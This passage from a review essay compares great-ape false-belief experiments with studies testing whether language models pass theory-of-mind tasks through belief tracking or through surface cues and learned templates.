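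An earlier experiment, which Kano and colleagues describe in their answer to Heyes, points to the same conclusion. Apes watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects. When the objects had changed places, the apes looked in anticipation at the hand's old target in its new position. When a mechanical claw made the same movements, they looked at both objects equally. This tested goals, not beliefs, but it suggests that apes expect things of agents that they don't expect of moving objects in general. Kano and colleagues also object that Heyes has to find a different low-level cue for every test that apes pass, which is the economy argument again.

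Removing the agents does not exclude the behaviour-rule explanation. The rule "agents search where they last saw things" doesn't apply to a semicircle, so an ape following it should favour neither box. Krupenye and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that apes predict behaviour from rules.

### The goggles test

To get round the logical problem, a test has to stop the subject from relying on what it knows about other people's behaviour. Heyes proposed such a test in 1998, and it became known as the goggles test. Povinelli and Vonk, who doubted that more experiments of the usual kind would help, adopted a version of it. A chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue bucket, and finds that she can see through the blue one when it is over her head but not the red one. Then, for the first time, she sees two people wearing these buckets on their heads, one in each colour, and has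 to decide which of them to beg from. If she picks the person in the blue bucket, she must have worked this out from her own experience, because she has never watched how people behave when wearing the buckets.

The cue in the test must be arbitrary, so that nothing about the colour blue suggests seeing, and the subject must never have watched anyone else behave with that cue. Povinelli's earlier experiments met neither condition. In them, chimpanzees could beg from a person with a bucket over her head or from one holding a bucket on her shoulder. They showed no preference, but a preference would have proved little, because they had had many chances to learn how people with covered faces behave.

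Chimpanzees have had mixed results on goggles tests. They did not beg more from a person in a see-through mask than from one in an opaque mask, and they did not follow the gaze of one more than the other. But in a 2015 study by Karg and colleagues, they did better when they had to steal food from a rival. They preferred to reach from behind a screen they knew was opaque, even though the other screen looked the same at that moment. Dogs have failed a test of this type, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

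Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), combined the goggles test with the stone film. They built two screens that looked identical from a distance, but an ape could see through one of them from close up. Of 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, 23 got to know the opaque screen and 24 the see-through one. An experimenter moved food and objects behind the screen for about five minutes in front of each ape, and for another minute or two the next day.

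All the apes then watched the same film. The man wheels in a screen and watches King Kong put an object under one of two boxes. He goes behind the screen, with his legs still showing. King Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds. An ape that has experienced the screen as opaque should think that he did not see King Kong move or remove the object, and should expect him to go for the first box. An ape that has experienced it as see-through should think that he watched the object go, so it has no reason to expect him to choose either box.

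The apes' first looks did not differ between the two groups (p = 0.46). Kano and colleagues found the effect in a second measure, which compares how long each ape looked at the two boxes:

score = (time on first box − time on other box) / (time on both boxes)

An ape that spends 1.5 seconds on the first box and 0.5 on the other scores 0.5, and an ape with no preference scores zero. Seventeen apes looked at neither box, so they had no score. The 13 scored apes in the opaque group favoured the first box (p = 0.019), while the 17 scored apes in the see-through group had no reliable preference (p = 0.42). The groups differed from each other (p = 0.033).

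Kano and colleagues anticipated several objections Heyes had made to a similar experiment with infants. They checked that both groups had watched the object's movements equally closely, chose cloth that the apes did not normally see, and had the same experimenter perform the same actions with each screen. The statistics are less reassuring, because with two measures a cautious researcher would want a p-value below 0.025, and the difference between the groups does not meet that threshold. The researchers also left out a round of trials that some apes had done with black screens, because one chimpanzee was afraid of the screens and the see-through version was hard to see through. These are sensible reasons, but leaving out data always gives researchers some room to arrive at a positive result.

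If the result is real, it counts against the simple rule, because both groups of apes saw the man do the same things but expected different things of him. A more complicated rule could still explain it. The apes might have learned only whether the screen blocks a line of sight, as they might learn whether a door is locked, and then applied a rule they already had, that agents search where they last had a clear line to the object. Kano and colleagues concede this, but answer that the apes would still have been learning how the screen affects their own seeing and applying that to someone else. That involves more than reading behaviour. Whether it amounts to attributing an experience of seeing depends on whether, for the ape, seeing is more than an open line between eyes and object.

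### Knowledge without belief

Apes might instead attribute knowledge, a third possibility that the discussion so far has left out. *Knowledge before Belief*, by Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, argues that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief and doesn't depend on it, and that most research on theory of mind has wrongly assumed the reverse. Philosophers have traditionally treated knowledge as belief with something added, such as truth and good reasons, which would mean that anyone who can attribute knowledge must first be able to attribute belief.

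Phillips and colleagues set out four features of knowledge. One can only know what is true, so an ape that attributes only knowledge cannot attribute a mistaken belief to anyone. Knowledge is also more than true belief. Suppose a man's house key has fallen out of his pocket without his noticing, but he has a forgotten spare in the other pocket. His belief that he has a key on him is true, but it isn't knowledge. Others can also know things that we don't. Finally, knowledge isn't tied to one sense, since people get it by hearing, touching and reasoning as well as by seeing. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the purpose of tracking knowledge is to learn about the world from others, for which a better-informed companion is more useful than a mistaken one.

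*Do non-human primates really represent others' ignorance?* (2019) makes a related but even more modest proposal. It credits primates with "awareness relations", which connect another individual to a fact that the primate itself takes to be true. When no such relation exists, the primate has no expectation about what the other individual will do, and doesn't think of him as ignorant. This fits the behaviour of the macaques that looked equally long whichever box the mistaken experimenter searched, and of the chimpanzees that distinguished an informed rival from an uninformed one but not from a mistaken one.

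It doesn't fit the tests that apes have passed. The accounts make different predictions about the films with the two boxes ("old box" means the one where the object was when the man, or the semicircle, last had it in view):

| What the ape relies on | Film with actors | Film with shapes | Screen the ape knows as opaque | Screen the ape knows as see-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed belief | Old box | No preference | Old box | No preference |
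| Attributed knowledge only | No preference | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Memory cues in the film | Old box | Old box | Same as for the see-through screen | Same as for the opaque screen |
| "Agents search where they last had a clear line to the object" | Old box | No preference | Old box | No preference |
| What the apes did | Old box | Slight lean to old box, could be chance | Looked longer at old box | No reliable preference |

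The first and fourth rows are identical, so the logical problem arises here too. The second row, in which apes attribute only knowledge, predicts no preference anywhere. Anyone who holds that view therefore has to doubt the looking results or explain them in some other way, and the poor record of anticipatory looking in toddlers gives them grounds to do so.

Kano, Call and Krupenye replied to critics who raised these doubts in *Primates pass dynamically social anticipatory-looking false belief tests* (2020). They point out that the main result has been replicated in new groups of apes and in macaques. They also argue that ignorance can't explain where the apes looked, since an ape that thought the man had no idea where the object was would have no reason to favour one box. The macaques that failed in 2011 may not have been very engaged, because they were tested outdoors with simple live events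 and many distractions. But they passed the knowledge version of the test under the same conditions.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill credit apes with tracking slightly more than what others know. In their account of minimal mindreading, a simple and inflexible system records where an agent last encountered an object, which they call registering, and keeps that record after the object has moved. The record functions like a belief about location and, unlike knowledge, can be out of date. This system would let an ape pass every false-belief test that apes have passed so far, but it should fail when the mistake is about what something is. For example, someone who sees the red side of a toy and then its blue side may believe that there are two toys, and a record of where she last encountered each thing doesn't capture this mistake. When Kano and colleagues reported the screen experiment, they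 named beliefs about identity as the next thing to test.

### Bonobos that point

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, asked whether apes can recognise ignorance and act on it. They tested three male bonobos, Nyota, Teco and Kanzi, who was famous for learning to communicate with people through symbols. Each sat across a table from an experimenter while a second person put food under one of three cups. If the experimenter found the food, the bonobo got it.

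In 48 practice trials, the experimenter watched the hiding and then uncovered the food, so the bonobos had no need to point. In the test trials, a barrier stood in front of him during the hiding. Each bonobo had 24 trials in which the barrier had a window and 24 in which it did not, mixed in with more practice trials. After the second person removed the barrier, the experimenter spent ten seconds looking over the cups twice and wondering aloud where the food was. He did this in both conditions, so his behaviour did not show whether he had seen the hiding.

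The bonobos pointed more often, and sooner, when their partner had not seen the hiding. The odds of pointing in the knowledge trials were 0.29 times those in the ignorance trials (p = 0.004, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). When they pointed, they usually chose the right cup. Nyota pointed much less in a control without a partner, so he wasn't just reaching for the food. Townrow and Krupenye conclude that bonobos can represent another's ignorance while retaining their own knowledge. Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three bonobos showed the effect and that she would like to see more animals tested. She had earlier found that wild chimpanzees give more alarm calls about a snake when their companions haven't noticed it. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, note that apes with little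 human contact seldom point, so the result may not carry over to most bonobos.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the task was too familiar. He cites Dennett's requirement that such a test be new to the subject, because otherwise past rewards can explain the response. The practice trials had taught the bonobos that food would arrive without pointing, and the trials with a window were almost the same as practice. In the trials without a window, a bonobo that didn't point got food only about a third of the time, because the experimenter had to guess among three cups. Tauzin's own earlier pointing study used a new situation and more animals. The apes in that study could adjust their pointing but, unlike human infants, did not do so to inform someone who lacked information.

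Townrow and Krupenye reported no sign of learning in their original paper, which counts against the idea that the bonobos worked out the rewards during the test. It doesn't rule out habits from the practice trials, or from years of pointing at things for people. The logical problem also applies, because the bonobos could have used the window as a visible cue without thinking about what the experimenter knew. Townrow and Krupenye describe his attention to the hiding as a cue that would work for either mind-reading or behaviour-reading. Screens that look alike, as in the goggles test, would remove that visible cue.

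A second objection is that, even if the bonobos weren't relying on rewards, they may have pointed because they had no expectation about what the experimenter would do, rather than because they thought him ignorant. In *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, Royka and Santos (2025) ask the reader to imagine being chained up in a dungeon, with the key just outside the window. When a stranger walks past, the prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but would still bang on the window and point at the key. To show that bonobos represent ignorance, researchers would need to find that they expect something specific of an ignorant person. For example, they might expect him to look for information, or be surprised if there were fifty places to look for food and he found it on his first try.

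Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, say that the bonobos may have made a prediction of this type, namely that their partner was unlikely to find the food unaided. They think this fits best with earlier evidence that apes track false beliefs, though that evidence is disputed. But they agree that their experiment alone can't rule out the other reading, and they endorse the tests that Royka and Santos propose. They also suggest that the answer may differ between species. Monkeys might track less than apes, apes might track knowledge, ignorance and simple beliefs, and only humans might track mistakes about what a thing is.

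## The case that language models which pass have theory of mind

Researchers can give a language model a false-belief test a thousand times, changing a single word of the story each time, and each trial starts with no memory of the earlier ones. This can't be done with an ape or a child, so in this respect researchers can gather stricter evidence about a model than psychologists have had about a five-year-old.

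One argument is that models should be held to the same standard as children. Psychologists credit a child with understanding belief once she has correctly answered a few questions about Sally or Maxi. They don't first examine how her brain produces the answers, and they seldom test her on a reversed version of the story. Suppose a model answers correctly on false-belief stories it has never seen, on matched true-belief controls, and on reversed versions of both. Anyone who credits the child but not the model should be able to name something that the child has shown and the model hasn't.

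Children learn about minds partly through language, so learning from text doesn't by itself show that a model lacks theory of mind. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) cites evidence that children who take part in more family discussions do better on theory-of-mind tests, and that people who grow up with very little language develop the ability late.

### Forty tasks, 640 prompts

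The argument depends on models passing tests this strict, and the best-known evidence that they do comes from the same study. Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models 40 false-belief tasks, half about containers with misleading labels and half about objects that someone moves. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021. The models learned from text collected before September 2021, so they probably had not seen these stories.

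In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then has to complete two sentences. The first has Sam open the bag and see that it is full of something, which checks that the model has followed the facts. The second has her phone a friend to say that she has found a bag full of something, which checks whether the model can predict her belief. Three true-belief controls change the story slightly:

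| Version | What Sam has to go on | What is in the bag | What she should tell her friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The wrong label | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| Open container | She looks inside, then reads the wrong label | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Correct label | A label that reads "popcorn" | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Informed character | The wrong label, and a cousin who tells her the truth | Popcorn | Popcorn |

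Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four versions, which made eight scenarios per task. Each scenario had two sentences to complete, so a task had 16 prompts and the whole set had 640. A model solved a task only if it got all 16 right.

The smaller and older models solved none of the tasks. Two OpenAI models, GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and GPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023), solved 20%. GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%, including 90% of the tasks about labels and 60% of those about moved objects. Kosinski compared this to the performance of six-year-old children, using the averages from Wellman's 178 studies. If anything, the comparison understates GPT-4's performance, because psychologists do not usually require a child to give 16 correct answers to pass a single task.

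In an earlier version of the study, GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks. Its score fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories at his reviewers' request, and to 20% when he added the true-belief controls. Most of the older model's apparent success therefore didn't depend on tracking what the character believed. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% to 75%.

Kosinski also fed GPT-4 the stories one sentence at a time and recorded how often it gave each answer. In one story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and then Mark moves the cat to a box. After reading that Mark had moved the cat, GPT-4 changed its answer about the cat's location to the box but still answered that John would look in the basket.

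### What the chance figure rules out

A model that guessed between two answers would get each prompt right half the time, so its chance of solving a task would be

(1/2)^16 = 1/65,536

or about 1 in 65,000. Over 40 tasks, it could expect to solve about 0.0006 of a task. GPT-4 solved 30, and even the models that scored 20% solved eight. Guessing can't explain any of these results.

But the calculation treats the 16 answers as independent, and they aren't if the model follows a rule. A model that always names what is really in the bag gets 14 of the 16 prompts right but never solves a task. A model that understands the facts of the story and follows the rule "Sam will name what is on the label, unless she looks inside or someone tells her what is there" gets all 16 right, and would do the same in every task with the same structure. Reversing the stories doesn't reveal that the model is using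 this rule, because the rule doesn't mention popcorn or chocolate.

Kosinski thinks superficial patterns in the language are unlikely to give the right answers across all eight scenarios. That is reasonable for crude patterns, such as assuming that the character is always wrong, but less convincing for the rule about labels, which resembles the behaviour rule that might explain the apes' results.

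He also found that the models' scores on the two kinds of task were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and took this as a sign that both depend on one ability. That may well be right, but general skill with language would produce the same correlation, since the 11 models ranged from very weak ones to GPT-4.

### What Kosinski claims

Kosinski's conclusion is more cautious than the argument from equal standards. He thinks models probably got some answers by recalling similar stories and others by chance or from patterns in the language, and asks the reader to consider that they got some by tracking mental states. In the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), he writes of a "ToM-like ability" that "may have emerged as an unintended by-product" of better language skills.

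The psychologist Tomer Ullman found that small changes to the stories made GPT-3-davinci-003 fail. Kosinski replied that a few failures can't show that an ability is absent, and that a model which fails when the container is transparent may just not understand transparency.

Kosinski also answers a philosophical objection, John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who follows written instructions for replying to Chinese messages. The replies look fluent, but the person understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. Kosinski agrees about the person in the room but thinks the comparison fits a single neuron better than a whole network. He argues that if someone replaced every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room that did the same job, the brain would still understand Chinese and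 have theory of mind, though one room alone would not. So theory of mind must appear somewhere between the single neuron and the full replica, and Kosinski leaves the reader to decide whether current models have reached that point.

Anyone who accepts the thought experiment has to accept that a machine could have theory of mind, but the thought experiment is not evidence for or against GPT-4 having it.

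### The same ability by a different route

A model that reliably predicts what mistaken people will do might use steps that no human mind takes. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that this would be no reason to deny it the ability, and they call the contrary view mechanistic chauvinism. In their example, a model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but a model that has learned a general method can, even if people use a different one. They judge the ability by how general and flexible the method is. If the definition of an ability includes the human way of carrying it out, no machine could have it, whatever experiments found.

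Millière and Rathkopf also object to treating every failure as proof that an ability is missing. They separate competence, the capacity to do a task under ideal conditions, from performance, how well the subject does on a given test. An animal looking in a mirror may fail to touch a mark on its face because it doesn't care about the mark. Similarly, a model may fail because of the question's format or because it has to answer without working through the problem first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to false-belief tests: a model that can't answer in the required form may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

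This is a good argument about what to look for, but it doesn't show that any model has found a general method. Millière and Rathkopf themselves warn that models can be right for the wrong reasons. Defenders of the models could also abuse the argument by blaming any failure on the test conditions. That excuse is credible only if someone names the condition, changes it and shows that the model then succeeds.

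### GPT-4 and the new curtains

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, did this for one of GPT-4's failures. They gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, 15 times each, and compared their results with human volunteers'. Counting the follow-up experiments, 1,907 people took part. Both people and models got nearly every false-belief question right, including those about newly written stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints, and explaining why characters say things that are not literally true.

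GPT-4 did worse than people on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get some new ones. The test then asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, beat the human volunteers on this one, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 runs.

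Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 now got every story right. It had apparently worked out what Lisa believed but had avoided a definite answer earlier, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid stating things without evidence.

The right answer in this follow-up was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that assumed everyone was ignorant would also have scored perfectly. The researchers therefore wrote new stories with three endings each. In one, Amanda meets Michael, once an awkward boy who wrote poetry, at a school reunion. She either makes fun of the awkward poet in her class, asks where the bar is, or asks Michael if he still writes poetry. The first ending suggests that she hasn't recognised him, and the third suggests that she has.

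GPT-4's answers changed with the ending, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B didn't distinguish the question about the bar from the question about poetry, and it reported an offensive remark in all three versions. Strachan and colleagues suspect that its perfect score on the original test came from a bias towards attributing ignorance. GPT-4 had probably understood the speaker better on that test, even though it failed and LLaMA2-70B passed.

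Strachan and colleagues claim only that the models' behaviour is consistent with reasoning about minds, not that the models reason as people do. They also tested 757 people on alterations like Ullman's. People failed on half of the alterations, so they share some of the failures that critics cite against models.

### Children at a keyboard

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with 73 Dutch and international school pupils aged seven to ten. The younger children took the Sally-Anne test and a set of stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffs, and the older ones answered questions about who thought what in two longer stories. For the first two tests, the models also got versions with new names and objects, and completely new stories built around the same kind of misunderstanding. Most models did worse than the children, but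 GPT-4 did better overall.

The seven- and eight-year-olds, however, averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the basic Sally-Anne test, which most children can pass at about four. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, a thesis that reprints the study, gives two reasons. The children had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, and they had to explain each answer to get full marks. Millière and Rathkopf say such conditions can hide an ability, and they hid the children's ability here. GPT-4's higher score is therefore poor evidence that it understood belief better than the children did.

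The test format also affected how well models did. GPT-3 did badly on van Duijn's open questions but fairly well in Kosinski's study, probably because Kosinski had it finish sentences.

### How recent models score

By 2026, the standard items had become too easy. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) repeated the 2023 tests with GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can reason in writing before they answer. Every model got full marks on the basic Sally-Anne stories, including the explanations. GPT-5 also got full marks on the stories about lies and jokes, where the other models made mistakes only on sarcasm and double bluff.

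The study used only three Sally-Anne stories, two adapted from the original, and some models wrote in their reasoning that they were looking at a classic false-belief test. De Haan and colleagues accept that familiarity with the test could explain the Sally-Anne scores, but not the improvement on other kinds of test. They think newer models find the right answer more reliably but have not acquired a new kind of theory of mind. On their account, the older models already had much of the ability, but odd wording disrupted it.

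You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, used much more complicated stories, in which the facts change several times and different characters learn of different changes. The simplest questions still ask only what one character believes, as the Sally-Anne test does. Each model answered 200 of these in its own words:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% |
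| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% |

These scores come from prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. When You and colleagues asked for it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 76% on the half of the stories written as narratives. People also find it hard to keep track of a long plot. Across all the questions, including much harder ones, human volunteers got 33.3% and the four models got between 34.0% and 56.2%. But the volunteers couldn't reread the stories, so this comparison is also unfair to the humans.

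Some support comes from a task that doesn't use stories. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play rock-paper-scissors against programs that planned ahead to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted to its opponent's depth and did better than the human players.

### Whether the standards are equal

The scores are no longer in much dispute. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), which reviews the arguments on both sides, accepts that models can succeed on tests made for humans. Researchers disagree about whether the same score is as good evidence of theory of mind in a model as it is in a child.

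False-belief tests may be easier for a language model than for a human. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model, unlike a child, has no point of view of its own to set aside, which may remove the part of the test that humans find hardest. A result in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) fits this suggestion. Adults who know where an object really is tend to let that knowledge affect their estimate of where a mistaken person will look. GPT-5 showed no such effect, and gave a probability of about 100% to the place that matched the character's belief.

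Second, psychologists already know that human adults attribute beliefs to each other, so the test only has to show whether a child has started to. Millière and Rathkopf themselves point out that conclusions from experiments on people rest on background assumptions about how people work, and that these can't be taken for granted in language models. A model's score therefore has to supply more of the evidence for theory of mind than a child's does. Psychologists have held apes to the same standard for decades, so it isn't a prejudice against machines.

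## The case that language models pass by using surface cues

Sceptics think language models pass the Sally-Anne test by relying on patterns in their training text. That text probably includes the story many times, often with the right answer and an explanation, whereas a child who takes the test has probably never heard it before. In the training text, a character who is out of the room when someone moves her marble nearly always looks for it where she left it.

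A model could pass a false-belief test in three ways without working out what anyone believes. It could have memorised the item and its answer. It could have learned a template from many versions of the story, such as "if someone moves an object while its owner is out, the owner looks where they left it". Or it could rely on a surface cue, a feature of the wording or layout that gives away the expected answer, such as which container is mentioned last.

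New stories guard against memorised items, but a model can still rely on a familiar template. Kosinski's 40 tasks were new to GPT-4, but they kept the structure of the children's tests. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) compares two stories of this kind. In one, Mark finds a bottle of beer labelled "wine". In the other, a computer engineer finds a hard drive that holds audio files but is labelled as holding video files. The topics differ, but the sentences match almost one for one. A model that had learned the pattern from other stories could complete both.

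### The transparent bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the plot of Kosinski's story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the original version, GPT-3-davinci-003 had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, and it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Ullman then made the bag transparent. Sam reads the label but can also see the popcorn, so she should believe that the bag contains popcorn. The model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

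The table shows what each way of answering predicts for this story and its variants. "Label" means the model names what is on the label, and "contents" means it names what is in the bag.

| What the model relies on | Original story | Same plot, new people and objects | Transparent bag, label comes last | Transparent bag, contents come last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A memorised item | Label | A guess | Label | Label |
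| The template | Label | Label | Label | Label |
| Whatever comes last | Label | Label | Label | Contents |
| What Sam can see | Label | Label | Contents | Contents |

Ullman's version is the third of these. The model's answer shows that it wasn't tracking what Sam could see, but is consistent with all three of the other explanations. He also noticed that having Sam read the label at the end strongly affected the answer, which suggests that the model used the order of events as a cue. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) similarly attributes models' failures when a friend has told Sam the truth to relying too heavily on the most recent or most noticeable signal. GPT-4 seems to have relied on this cue much less, since it solved most of Kosinski's label tasks, which include a control in which Sam reads the wrong label last.

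Ullman altered the stories in seven other ways, some of them using Kosinski's story about John, Mark and the cat:

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and Sam believes her | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | The first container | 94% |
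| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | The first container | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | The first container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The first container | 99% |

The last result is the best evidence that the model is following a template. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so predicting his belief takes no more reasoning than predicting John's. A model that has learned "the person who comes back is wrong" would make this mistake.

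Other results show that the model was not following a fixed template. Ullman also had it finish a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. With the original bag, "chocolate" got 82% and "popcorn" 14%. With the transparent bag, "chocolate" got 36% and "popcorn" 58%, so the transparency did affect this answer. An early version of Ullman's paper had reported the wrong answer here too, because an extra space between two sentences of the prompt made "chocolate" the more likely answer again. A double space would not change what a reader concludes about Sam, so at least some of the model's answer depended on the surface of the text.

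Ullman argues that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine got a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right but failed completely on 213 × 261, nobody would say it was 99% of the way to knowing multiplication, because the failure suggests that it has memorised a table. This is a good argument when the hard item requires only the ability being tested, but it is less obvious that this is true of the transparent bag.

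### Alterations in bulk

Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's changes to the rest of Kosinski's stories, which gave them 183 items. On the original stories about moved objects, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly. It got 83.3% when someone told the character about the move and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It got 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the containers instead of in them.

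An older model, GPT-3-davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those last two. It may have been close to guessing, since each question had two plausible answers. GPT-4's score of zero shows that it wasn't guessing. It gave the answer to the classic test every time, apparently because it had learned that answer too well.

In another story, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while both of them are in the room. When asked where Natalie will look for the ring, ChatGPT wrongly chose box A and explained that she had not seen the move. The story never says that Natalie left. ChatGPT answered as if she had, following the plot of the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally is out of the room when her marble is moved.

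Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might have this effect. People seldom write down what is obvious, so few stories describe someone looking for an object and finding it where it plainly is, and a model learns to predict surprises. Developers also train models to be helpful, which may lead them to treat every detail as relevant. On this account, a model gives weight to the label on a transparent bag because a cooperative storyteller would have a reason for mentioning it.

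Shapira and colleagues also tried to find out whether models had trained on the test items. One benchmark they used, SocialIQa, has a second set of questions that its creators have kept off the internet. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about equally well on the public and the secret questions. Shapira and colleagues call this result inconclusive. It also provides little evidence about whether models trained on the Sally-Anne test, because SocialIQa covers everyday social situations. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test items from BIG-bench, a large collection of benchmarks.

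### Stories chosen because models fail them

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for failures. Its program builds stories from a list of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an apple, salt it, talk in private or in public, watch in secret, or miss something because they are distracted. After every action, the program updates a record of the facts and of each character's beliefs, so it can produce questions and correct answers without a language model.

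The program writes each story with one target model in mind. It adds three actions at a time, puts questions about the unfinished story to the model, and continues from whichever version has the lowest value of

(share of questions the model gets right) + (penalty if the story is unlikely to meet the requirements)

The requirements include the number of characters. The penalty is small, so the search mostly looks for stories that the model gets wrong. It tries up to 50 unfinished versions for each story it produces.

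Across 18 combinations of actions, with 90 stories in each, GPT-4o's accuracy on these stories ranged from 9% to 77% and averaged about 38%. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 75% and averaged about 30%.

Even these averages come from stories that the program picked for being hard. Suppose a model gets 80% of all questions right, with its mistakes scattered at random, and someone gives it 50 stories with five questions each. It has a 95% chance of getting two or fewer questions right on at least one story. Anyone who kept only the worst story would usually report a score of 40% or less, half the model's true accuracy. The program's search is more purposeful than this, but its scores also reflect the selection of hard stories. They show that a program can find failures, but they don't measure the share of ordinary stories that a model understands.

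The failures also don't fit the template explanation very well. About half of the questions had the same answer for every character, so the model only had to keep track of what had happened. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions on which the characters differed. Llama showed the same pattern. Sclar and colleagues think the models had lost track of events, though a model that had learned to expect false beliefs might also do badly when everyone agrees. The stories were clear enough, since a human check of 100 questions matched the program's answers 99% of the time.

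Sclar and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 79,700 questions about stories their program had generated. Its score on ToMi, an older benchmark of Sally-Anne stories, rose from 68% to 95%. It also did well on stories with more characters and events than those it had trained on, so it had learned more than a list of answers. But it did not improve on FANToM, a benchmark that uses long conversations. Training on one family of stories can therefore greatly raise a model's score on a standard test without making it better at tracking beliefs in general.

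### Training for the test

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the journal that had published Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) think the jump in scores between older and newer models makes it likely that developers trained or engineered the newer ones to solve false-belief tests. The jump is weak evidence for this, because newer models had also improved at many other things. They also propose checking whether a model attributes false beliefs to characters who have none, for instance when the container is transparent, as a model trained this way should.

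GPT-4 had already done this in Shapira and colleagues' experiments. The result doesn't show that OpenAI trained it to do so, because a model could pick up the same habit from ordinary text, where the Sally-Anne test often appears. Pang and colleagues point out that both the text and the human feedback used in training come from people who have a theory of mind, so patterns in that data may be enough to pass the tests. Some psychologists use language models to measure this effect. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a study in which Sean Trott and colleagues used GPT-3's log odds on false-belief stories to estimate what word patterns alone predict. If people's answers still depend on the character's knowledge after accounting for that estimate, people must be drawing on something besides word patterns.

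Pang and colleagues want tests with an entirely new pattern, not just new names and objects. Kosinski does not seem to have published a reply. His true-belief controls meet part of the objection, but they are still stories about labels and containers. The economic games that Sohail and colleagues used are closer to what Pang and colleagues want. In one game, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer, a program that predicts what the player expects, decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players did. Familiarity with the Sally and Anne story would not help a model play this game, although the model might have read about the game itself.

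### What else an altered story can test

A model that fails on the transparent bag may still understand belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story a little at a time to find out which step the models were missing. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, many of the errors disappeared when this was stated explicitly in the story.

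This supports Kosinski's earlier reply to Ullman. But spelling out the inference also brings the story closer to stating the answer, because a model hardly needs to infer what Sam believes when the story already includes her recognising the popcorn. Transparency is also irrelevant to the cases where Sam wrote the label herself or the question is about Mark.

Some of the altered stories are also poor test items. If Sam can't read and can't see into the bag, she has no reason to think it holds popcorn either, so neither answer is right. In the story with the transparent containers, Ullman kept the sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader could reasonably take as a hint that John is still mistaken. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their data may be ambiguous too.

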